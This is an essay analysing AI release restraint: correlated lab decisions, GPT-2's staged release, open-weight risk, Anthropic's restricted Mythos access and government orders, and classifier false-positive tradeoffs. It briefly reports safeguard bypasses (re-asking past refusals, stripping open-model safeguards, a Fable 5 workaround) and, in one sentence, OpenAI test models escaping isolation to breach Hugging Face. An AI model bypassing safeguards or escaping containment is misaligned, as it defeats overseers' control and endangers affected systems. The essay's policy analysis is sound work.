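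### When the developers think alike

The 0.001% figure depends on the five developers making their mistakes independently, which is hard to believe. Researchers take their beliefs with them when they move between companies, and the companies all face the same critics and sell to similar customers.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that a shared belief decides the question for all five developers, and that this belief has the usual 10% chance of being wrong. Otherwise, they judge independently. The chance that all five wrongly withhold rises to about 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, which is 2,000 times the earlier figure. The chance that at least one wrongly releases falls only from 41% to 35%. So a slight tendency to think alike does little to prevent a bad release but makes all five wrongly withholding far more likely. If the developers always think alike, they behave like a single company, and both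 chances are 10%.

Some companies do seem to be making the same choice. Ben Brooks argues in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that American developers are converging on publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which is stronger and closed. Meta, which had long championed open models, delayed its largest one and suggested it might keep future models behind paywalls.

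If five companies all withhold, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right than the agreement of five disinterested experts would be. Even if five independent companies would almost never all withhold by mistake, the agreement could just as well be evidence that these companies are not independent. A company that sells access to a model has an obvious reason not to give the weights away, whatever it believes about safety, and its rivals have the same reason.

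Open coordination goes further. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes as part of a wider industry push to slow down. If this push led five companies to agree that none would release a model until all were satisfied, any one of them could block a release, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same curse "with merely the sign reversed", so the figures for releasing and withholding are swapped.

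| How the five companies decide | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one can veto a release | 0.001% | 41% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

These figures again assume independent judgments and a 10% chance of error. A majority vote does well because it fails only if three companies make the same mistake. It would be clearly better than both of the other arrangements if the only aim were to get the answer right.

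But it would not give the five companies the right to decide for everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three parties able to do something that will affect millions of people. Two of the three favour it and nearly all the people affected oppose it, so a vote among the three would approve it. Such a vote also leaves out anyone who could have built the technology but chose not to because it seemed too dangerous, so the voters are likely to be more enthusiastic than informed people in general.

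Joint restraint has worked reasonably well before. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The scientists had decided in advance what would end their pause, and an agreement among AI companies that didn't do this would be much harder to defend.

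If all five companies refuse a hospital the model it needs, the hospital cannot get it elsewhere. Each company might truthfully say that it was only declining to sell its own product, but together they control access to the model. Whether they signed an agreement or merely read the same safety papers makes no difference to the hospital, but it does affect the remedy, because a government can order companies to end an agreement but cannot order them to reach different conclusions about safety.

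### GPT-2, 2019

The best-known attempt by one company to hold back a language model began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2. The model had learned to write coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because it was concerned about malicious uses, and it published a much smaller version instead. A thread on a programmers' forum, *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, quotes the uses OpenAI had in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. One commenter in the thread remarked that people can also use cars to harm others.

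OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. It measured size in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

| Month in 2019 | Version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Larger models generally wrote more reliably. According to a report VentureBeat quoted at the time, staggering the releases allowed "time for risk analyses".

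Other groups could release a model like GPT-2 without waiting for OpenAI. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip designer Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. If those groups had judged independently, with the 10% chance of error used above, there would have been at least a 41% chance of somebody publishing a full-size model too early. But nobody had published one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, decided against releasing the large version. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington built a similar model called GROVER and withheld its large versions. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a version about as big as those already public.

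OpenAI's restraint achieved more than the simple model predicts, because others followed its example. Shevlane's thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, argues that staged release depends on this kind of coordination. The coordination was also fragile, since one of the people who reproduced GPT-2 was an undergraduate. By November other developers had released larger language models, so in its last few months the restriction probably kept very little from anyone. OpenAI announced the release of the full GPT-2 on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). It explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

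By November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse, though it had seen some discussion of spam and phishing and admitted it could not know of every threat. Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute used extra training to get GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

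The lack of misuse could mean that the alarm was false or that the restriction worked, and nine months is a short time in which to look. A better test of the delay is whether OpenAI learned anything that affected its decision, and it did. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the August version, and OpenAI said that this made it more inclined to release the full model. Waiting also deprived people of little, because anyone could use the smaller versions in the meantime. The restriction seems to me defensible on its merits, though it probably protected people from very little.

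The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI within weeks of the first announcement. It expressly left open whether withholding the model was correct, and its objections were closer to the question of legitimacy. It objected that OpenAI had listed dangers without rigorously assessing them, and had let a few journalists but no academics try the full model, which led to headlines about a "robot apocalypse". OpenAI had also called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it. EFF replied that no vendor could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. It doubted that one organisation could assess the effects of its own work objectively, and wanted OpenAI to consult a wider group before making such decisions.

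OpenAI addressed some of these complaints. By August it had given four research institutions access to the full model, and in November it published the weights. But it picked the institutions and set the timetable itself. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

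### The case for publishing anyway

Critics who favor open access start from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this is the risk to measure when judging open models. If a criminal can already write a convincing phishing email with a model on his laptop, withholding a better one does little to stop him, and honest users lose access to it.

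Brooks builds on this, writing in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages and that there was little evidence of open models materially raising the risk of catastrophe. Others can also prevent harm after a model is released. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can repair flaws, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can control who gets the ingredients of a weapon. He concludes that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict them should produce evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence.

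The evidence about hacking has changed since Brooks wrote. According to Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This is the kind of specific evidence Brooks asks for, but it covers only software, so he could still maintain his position on pandemics.

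Marginal risk can also mislead when developers assess it one release at a time. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can correctly say it added very little risk, but together they may have added a great deal. An evaluator should compare a new model with a fixed starting point, such as what criminals could do two years ago, as well as with last month's best release.

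People often stretch the argument into the claim that a developer may as well release a model because somebody else soon will. Suppose that a model brings a benefit *b* and does harm *h* in each month that people have it, and that a rival will publish an equivalent in *m* months whatever happens. Releasing it now adds

*m*(*b* − *h*).

If *m* is small, the decision matters less, but the right choice still depends on whether *b* is bigger than *h*, because the rival's release reduces the extra benefit and the extra harm of going first in the same proportion. Waiting does better than this calculation suggests only if someone uses the *m* months to reduce the harm that follows.

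Brooks's argument about power is harder to answer. He warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent their most important tools from a few companies that they cannot inspect or control. He concedes that openness may not prevent this, because only a few rich companies can afford to build frontier models, and they may attach restrictive licences. But published weights do protect people who already rely on a model. AISI, which worries about open models more than he does, agrees that users can depend on them because no provider can change or discontinue them. If the clinic that dismissed its typists had been running its own copy of the dictation model, the developer could not have changed or discontinued it.

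The clinic can count on keeping the model because the developer cannot take it back, but the developer cannot take it back from a ransomware gang either. The developer also cannot rely on the model to refuse the gang's requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Brooks accepts that nobody may be able to recall an open model if its dangers are discovered later. He thinks this is a reason for more testing before release, while defenders of restraint think it is a reason not to release some models at all.

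Releasing a model's weights also helps outsiders check the company's claims about it. An auditor with the weights can look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to plant security holes in the code it writes. An auditor limited to an interface the developer controls can see much less. A company can meet part of this need by giving the weights to a few trusted examiners, roughly as OpenAI did with the full GPT-2, but critics will reasonably doubt examiners the company picked.

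Open models also help people defend computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since a technology company can use an open model immediately, while a small hospital may have nobody who knows how.

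Much of Brooks's essay is about laws, so it applies less strongly to private decisions. A company can reasonably keep its own weights private on weaker evidence than a legislature would need to stop everyone from releasing theirs, but only while someone else is still publishing good models.

### How much time a restriction buys

Several organisations have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch combines many tests into a single index of general ability, and AISI measures hacking skill.

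| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and in simulated computer networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier in the simulated networks. AISI trusts the network result less because it had fewer networks than tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. AISI therefore thinks the gap has narrowed, though Epoch's later estimate gives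 little sign that it is still narrowing. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

If the lag of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model as good at hacking would appear between August and November. Anthropic's partners would have that long to repair their software. That time is useful to a large company with a security team, but a small water utility may need longer just to find the money.

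The lag also limits how much a restriction harms the public. Even if Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to itself for ten years, people would probably wait months rather than years for something comparable. An estimate of the deaths due to one company's long delay should therefore count only the time until an equivalent appears, if that is shorter than the delay. The same limit applies to the protection a restriction provides, so a company that says its rivals are only five months behind cannot claim to have protected the world for ten years.

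These estimates come from models that were mostly released in the usual way, and restricting a model might change the lag. Developers can improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers (distillation), but only if they have access to the stronger model, so withholding it may delay them longer than the average lag suggests. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By Epoch's estimate, GLM-5.3 had not done so when it launched in August, because it was 6 to 7 months behind the leading models and Mythos Preview was more recent than that.

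Z.ai also showed some restraint with GLM-5.3, a model that could help people break into computers. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security companies took part, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such abilities. OpenAI had taken nine months to release a model that wrote plausible paragraphs, but it could only object when Z.ai took two weeks over a model with more dangerous abilities.

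### Restraint that depends on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic made its restraint depend on its competitors. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

It makes sense for a company to pause only when it has a lead. If it pauses while others continue, it gives up customers and influence, and another company, perhaps a less careful one, releases the dangerous model anyway. But if every company adopts this rule, two that are level with each other will both keep going, so the rule won't restrain them when they are racing hardest.

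The rule also means that Anthropic would pause only when it had a significant lead, which is when its customers would have the fewest alternatives. Its decision would then have the most power over other people, and they would have the best reason to ask who gave it that power. A pause by a company in third place would raise little concern about legitimacy, but it would also do hardly any good.

Any restriction meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation faces the same trade-off. If rivals will supply the ability anyway, the people refused access lose little and the public gains little protection. If rivals won't, the restriction may prevent a disaster, but the company is then deciding for everyone. So a restriction usually can't be both pointless and tyrannical, as critics sometimes claim, or both vital and nobody else's business, as defenders sometimes claim.

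A company could instead promise to pause if its rivals do the same. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Sam Altman endorsed Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, and that others objected that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. Chinese companies built both of the open-weight models in AISI's tests, so if only American companies agreed to pause, people could still download a model a few months behind. That would weaken both the complaint about gatekeeping and the protection the pause provides. An agreement that included the Chinese developers could keep a dangerous ability from spreading, but it would also leave people with no other supplier, so the companies would need much better authority for it than their own good intentions.

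The trade-off does not apply when the danger comes from a fault in one company's model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model was not good enough at staying within the limits that users set. A rival that releases a well-behaved model does not reproduce that fault. Withholding the model could therefore prevent all the harm it would have done, and OpenAI's customers could still use other models.

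## Judging selective access: who is let in, and who chooses

The objection to restriction looks strongest when access is selective, because those who are let in gain an advantage over those who are not. OpenAI gave none of its customers such an advantage when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for all of them. The best-documented case of selective access is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it chooses.

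### What Mythos Preview could do, and who got it

In the weeks before announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give someone with an ordinary user account complete control of a machine. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, the last model Anthropic had released to the public, found about 500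 unknown flaws in open-source software, while Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands and write the code to exploit them.

Someone who finds a software flaw can repair it or use it to break in, and Anthropic had no reliable way to allow repairs while blocking break-ins. In May it added that no other company had a reliable way either. It also expected rivals to catch up soon, so it decided to give the people who maintain important software a head start.

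All eleven partners Anthropic named in April were American. Only one, JPMorganChase, was a bank, and none ran a hospital, a power grid or a water supply. Anthropic described the other 40 or so as organisations that build or maintain critical software. Thousands of organisations fit that description, and the announcement did not explain how Anthropic had chosen among them. Some of the partners also had close business ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models, and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes Amazon as its main cloud-computing backer. These ties don't show favouritism, because the three companies run so much of the world's software that almost any list would include them, but without published criteria nobody outside Anthropic could rule it out.

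By 22 May, the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla tested the model on its Firefox browser and fixed 271 flaws in one version, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Other organisations spent two months lobbying to get in, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. In April, Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more, but the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. The announcement, *Expanding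 Project Glasswing* (2026), acknowledged that the first group had included few organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic opens the programme to about 150 more |
| 9 June | Glasswing partners get a successor, Mythos 5, and the public gets Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards |
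| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to switch off both new models for everyone |
| 26 June | Some American organisations get Mythos 5 back |
| 1 July | The public gets Fable 5 back |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to the model after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on. At the time, no European institution could see the findings. The Next Web reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, eventually became the first EU institution to gain access. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes a defence of the delay, that Britain's AI Security Institute had a "proven track record" while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Competence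 is a sensible criterion for choosing who handles a dangerous model, but an agency can hardly build a record of testing such models without access to them.

OpenAI was also vetting applicants, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the company's cybersecurity model to a select group of approved users and said he wanted to help secure companies and infrastructure quickly. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI also offered the European Commission access to a new model while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. An applicant turned down by one supplier may be accepted by the other, but this is much less likely if both prefer the same sort of customer, such as large American companies.

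### Does a head start protect the people left out?

The main defence of Glasswing is that it makes everyone safer, including people who never get the model. A small water utility runs mostly software that others wrote, so it can benefit when they fix flaws. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update gets the repair. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker put up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, and the fix protects people who, for the most part, have probably never heard of wolfSSL.

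Criminals may, however, shift their attacks to organizations without access. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts a year to break into 100 similar banks, ten at each, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each bank then suffers one break-in a year. If 20 banks get a powerful model and become so hard to attack that the criminals divide all their attempts among the other 80, each of those faces 12.5 attempts and suffers 1.25 break-ins. But if the 20 banks also use the model to repair software that all 100 share, and this cuts the success rate from 10% to 6%, the excluded banks suffer only 0.75 break-ins each.

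The banks left out break even when the success rate falls to 8%, a drop of one fifth, because one fifth of the banks got the model. More generally, if the number of attempts stays the same and criminals abandon the protected targets, those left out gain when the shared repairs cut the success rate by a larger fraction than the share of targets given access.

Glasswing passes this test easily for the general public. It had about 200 members by June, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. If criminals choose their targets from all of these, the repairs need to reduce their success rate by only about 0.1%. The test is much harder to pass in an industry with few firms. If half of a country's large banks are members and some criminals attack only large banks, the repairs have to halve those criminals' success rate before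 the other banks benefit.

The repairs also have to arrive in time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. If they had started on 7 April and continued at the same pace, they would need about ten and a half months to fix all 530. Anthropic expected the pace to increase and thought its count missed some fixes. But in June it estimated that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so many flaws could still be unfixed when attackers get a model that can find them. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. A water utility that takes a year to install updates could therefore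 be in more danger after a fix is published than before.

Some benefits never reach outsiders. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This helped the bank and its customer but not competing banks, and it may have led the fraudster to target one of them next. The head-start defence covers repairs to software that other people use, so a company that relies on it should either limit members to that work or admit competing firms at the same time.

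The defence also cannot explain why a particular organisation was excluded. It gives a reason to admit some organisations before the general public, but not to admit one bank and refuse its competitor, because admitting both would have protected more people. Anthropic would need another reason, such as a higher risk that the competitor would leak the model, or too little computing power to serve both.

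### Is every criterion too political for a company?

Some critics think that no such reason could be good enough, because any sensible criterion raises questions that a private company should not answer. Suppose Anthropic decided to favour democracies, which seems reasonable for a tool that can break into government computers. It would have to decide which countries are democratic enough. If two groups both claimed to be a country's government, it would have to give the model to one or neither. It would have to tell when an ally had stopped being a democracy, which political scientists find hard to judge while it is happening, and decide what to do if a powerful autocracy demanded the model after smaller countries had received it.

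A less ambitious principle, such as giving trustworthy defenders the model first, has the same problem. An American company may think first of firms whose systems Americans use, while someone in a smaller country may trust her own government's security agency more. On this argument, an independent body answerable to elected politicians should set the criteria and oversee how companies apply them.

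The criterion Anthropic gave in June sounds more technical, but it still favours some people over others. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack that closed every hospital in Denmark would affect about six million. Danish hospitals might still benefit because they buy software from a large supplier that is a member, and Anthropic offered the figure as a description of most members, not as a minimum. Choosing members this way may also be the best way to protect as many people as possible. But someone who thinks every country should be able to defend its own hospitals would choose differently, and knowing more about software would not settle the disagreement.

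The critics are right that the choice is political, but that doesn't mean a company may never make it. Surgeons decide which patient gets a kidney, and that is acceptable largely because they follow rules that other people adopted in public. No such rules existed for Mythos Preview in April, and refusing everybody or admitting everybody would also have been a political choice. Like the driver who blocks a damaged bridge until the police come, Anthropic could claim some authority to choose for a short time. It had already been talking to American officials. It also suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might be the best home for this work "in the medium term", but six months later it was still running the programme itself.

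### When officials did the choosing

In June 2026 the US government took over much of the choice of who gets access, which makes it possible to test what people object to. If the problem with Glasswing was that a private company made that choice, government approval should have been an improvement.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies could voluntarily show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. Officials had not yet worked out how this would operate when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June the company was ordered to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.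 Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried on the same task could produce the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks that other public models did not already pose. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity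 industry" thought the order had a factual basis.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials names and they gave feedback. On the same day, the government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back. It kept Fable 5 off for several more days, even though that was the safer version. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it cleared GPT-5.6 for a public launch on 9 July.

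The government had a reason to step in. A source told Axios that officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for such powerful models, and Anthropic had publicly warned about what Mythos could do. The restrictions were also short, lasting 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6. If a company can claim temporary authority to act in an emergency, surely an elected government can too.

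Hardly anyone outside the government seems to have liked the result. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said that the country now had an informal licensing system with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Other critics told Fortune that applicants had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal, so officials could favour some companies. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, thought the government was right to stop ignoring the dangers, but said that deciding secretly, case by case, was roughly the wrong way to do it. He also quotes Andrew Curran's point that such a policy delays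 releases without slowing development, which widens the gap between what AI companies have and what the public can use.

OpenAI complied with the request but disliked it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman told his staff that approving customers this way was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) added that the arrangement kept the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The same complaint applies to OpenAI's own restricted programmes, though OpenAI can answer that those programmes limit a few dangerous abilities, while this arrangement limited the whole model.

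These people object to how officials chose, not to their having chosen. Trahan wants a law, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process, set out in law, that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Most of them did not complain about Glasswing in the same statements, and several had interests at stake, so their reaction alone can't prove that private gatekeeping bothers people for the same reason.

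The Europeans provide better evidence because they objected to both private and government control over access. While the EU was still waiting for Mythos, Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe cannot depend on "private companies or decisions taken outside Europe" to protect itself. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objected that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company for a place in Glasswing, and that the US government had then shown it could block access overnight without consulting anyone in Europe. On Pettit's account of freedom, these are the same complaint, because Europeans depended on someone who could refuse them at will, whether a chief executive or a foreign official.

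Part of the objection is to arbitrary choice, and that part remains when a government chooses instead of a company. Americans elected the president whose officials approved the list, so "Nobody elected Altman" cannot be the whole complaint. But clear rules would not satisfy everybody, because even if Washington published excellent criteria, Gozi could still object that Europeans had no vote on them. A fair scheme therefore has to limit the discretion of whoever chooses and also give the people it affects some say in the rules.

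Official selection can leave rejected customers with fewer alternatives than private selection does. A bank that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI, but on 26 June the same officials were controlling access to both companies' best models, so a customer they rejected had nowhere equivalent to go. A government can offer forms of accountability that a company usually doesn't, such as courts, elections and legislators who can demand an explanation, but in June it offered rejected customers very little of this.

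### Questions to put to any scheme

It is fair to hold Anthropic to the standard it set for the government. The table presents that standard as questions a regulator or a rejected applicant could ask.

| Question | How Glasswing answered |
|---|---|
| Did the company publish its criteria? | Partly. In June it described the harm that an attack on a member would cause, but it gave no rule for choosing among applicants and did not name the new members. |
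| How does it treat foreigners and small applicants? | It favoured American firms at first, and by June had members in more than 15 countries. Small organisations benefit mainly through their suppliers. |
| Can a rejected applicant appeal? | The announcements from April to June described no way to do so. |
| When does the restriction end? | Anthropic set no date. It said it would release models of this ability to everyone once it had good enough safeguards. |
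| Do people outside share the benefits? | Yes, through repairs to common software, free tools and money for open-source security. |

Glasswing does best on the last question. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and offered qualifying security teams the tools it had built with its partners. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced $35 million in credits for organisations helping maintain open-source software. Anthropic also sells a service that searches customers' code with its public models. Customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They worked much faster than the open-source volunteers because they were repairing their own code. Organisations outside Glasswing can therefore still find and fix many flaws with public models, though Mozilla's results suggest that they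 will miss many that Mythos would find.

Small applicants are the hardest group to treat fairly. Anthropic sensibly required every new member to meet its security requirements, since a thief could steal access from a careless one. But a small utility with two technicians will struggle to meet requirements that a large bank already meets. It could apply jointly with other utilities, or a qualified contractor could run the model for all of them and report what it finds. If Anthropic offers neither option, a seemingly neutral rule will shut out most of the organisations least able to defend themselves.

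Outsiders need to know who applied, as well as who got in, to check how a scheme treats small applicants. Suppose 500 large organisations and 1,500 small ones apply, and the company admits 150 large and 50 small. It has accepted 30% of the large applicants and about 3% of the small ones. This may be justified, because an attack on a large organisation usually hurts more people. But the company should then be able to show that it treats a small supplier with millions of users the same as a large one with as many. It could publish the numbers of applicants and members by size and country without naming anyone, so it can't refuse on the grounds that a list of members would help attackers.

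An appeal can be quick and keep secrets safe. The company could tell each rejected applicant which requirement it failed, and have someone outside its sales and policy teams reconsider the case within two weeks. That person would need the power to admit the applicant, because a reviewer who can only make recommendations may catch honest mistakes but leaves the company with as much discretion as before. A reviewer from outside the company would be better still, particularly when the applicant competes with the company or one of the members.

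The company could tie the scheme's end date to the danger that justifies restricting access. It could promise to check every three months whether anyone can download a model equally good at hacking and, once they can, to open access or explain publicly why it will not. It could also release a model's harmless abilities earlier. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic did this with Fable 5, giving the public most of a similar model's abilities while reserving the most dangerous ones for its partners.

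The October version of Anthropic's programme may do better on some of these questions. Security teams now apply for the level of access that suits their work, and existing Glasswing members move into a level called Specialized Access. This gives a small foreign hospital a way to apply, which it lacked in April, when the company picked its partners and everyone else had to lobby. How much the hospital gains will depend on whether Anthropic explains a rejection and whether anyone can reverse it.

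## Judging refusals, thresholds and limits on use

If Anthropic turns down a hospital's application for one of its access levels, the hospital at least learns of the decision. Most people encounter restrictions through a classifier, a program that scores each request to a model for danger. It may block a request or pass it to a weaker model without anyone at the company looking at the case.

The developer has to choose how dangerous a request must look before the classifier blocks it. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also turns away more people with good reasons to ask, and a higher one does the opposite. Only a classifier that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would avoid this tradeoff.

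### 526 harmless requests for each attack

Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. On average it blocks 9.5 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 526 harmless requests for each malicious one.

The ratio is this bad because attackers are rare, even though the filter is very accurate. If 100 of the million requests were malicious, the same filter would block only 53 harmless requests for each attack it stopped, but if one were malicious, it would block more than 5,000. A developer rarely knows how many requests are malicious, because it can't count the ones it fails to notice.

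Whether it is worth blocking 526 harmless requests to stop one attack depends on how much harm the attack would do and on what people do after they are blocked. Suppose each block costs a harmless user $20 worth of time. The filter then costs users $100,000, so it is worthwhile only if each attack it stops would have done more than about $10,500 of damage. A user who can get the answer from another model may lose only $1. But attackers may also be able to use another model. If only one in ten blocked attackers gives up, the filter prevents a tenth as much harm. The table shows how harmful each attack must be for the filter to break even.

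| Cost of each harmless block | Every blocked attacker gives up | One in ten gives up |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10,526 | $105,263 |
| $1 | $526 | $5,263 |

A phishing email that steals $300 falls below every figure in the table, so this filter would cost more than it saves even in the best case. An attack with a one in a million chance of killing ten million people has an expected death toll of ten, which justifies the filter in every case. So a company can sensibly be strict about requests involving pathogens while staying relaxed about phishing emails.

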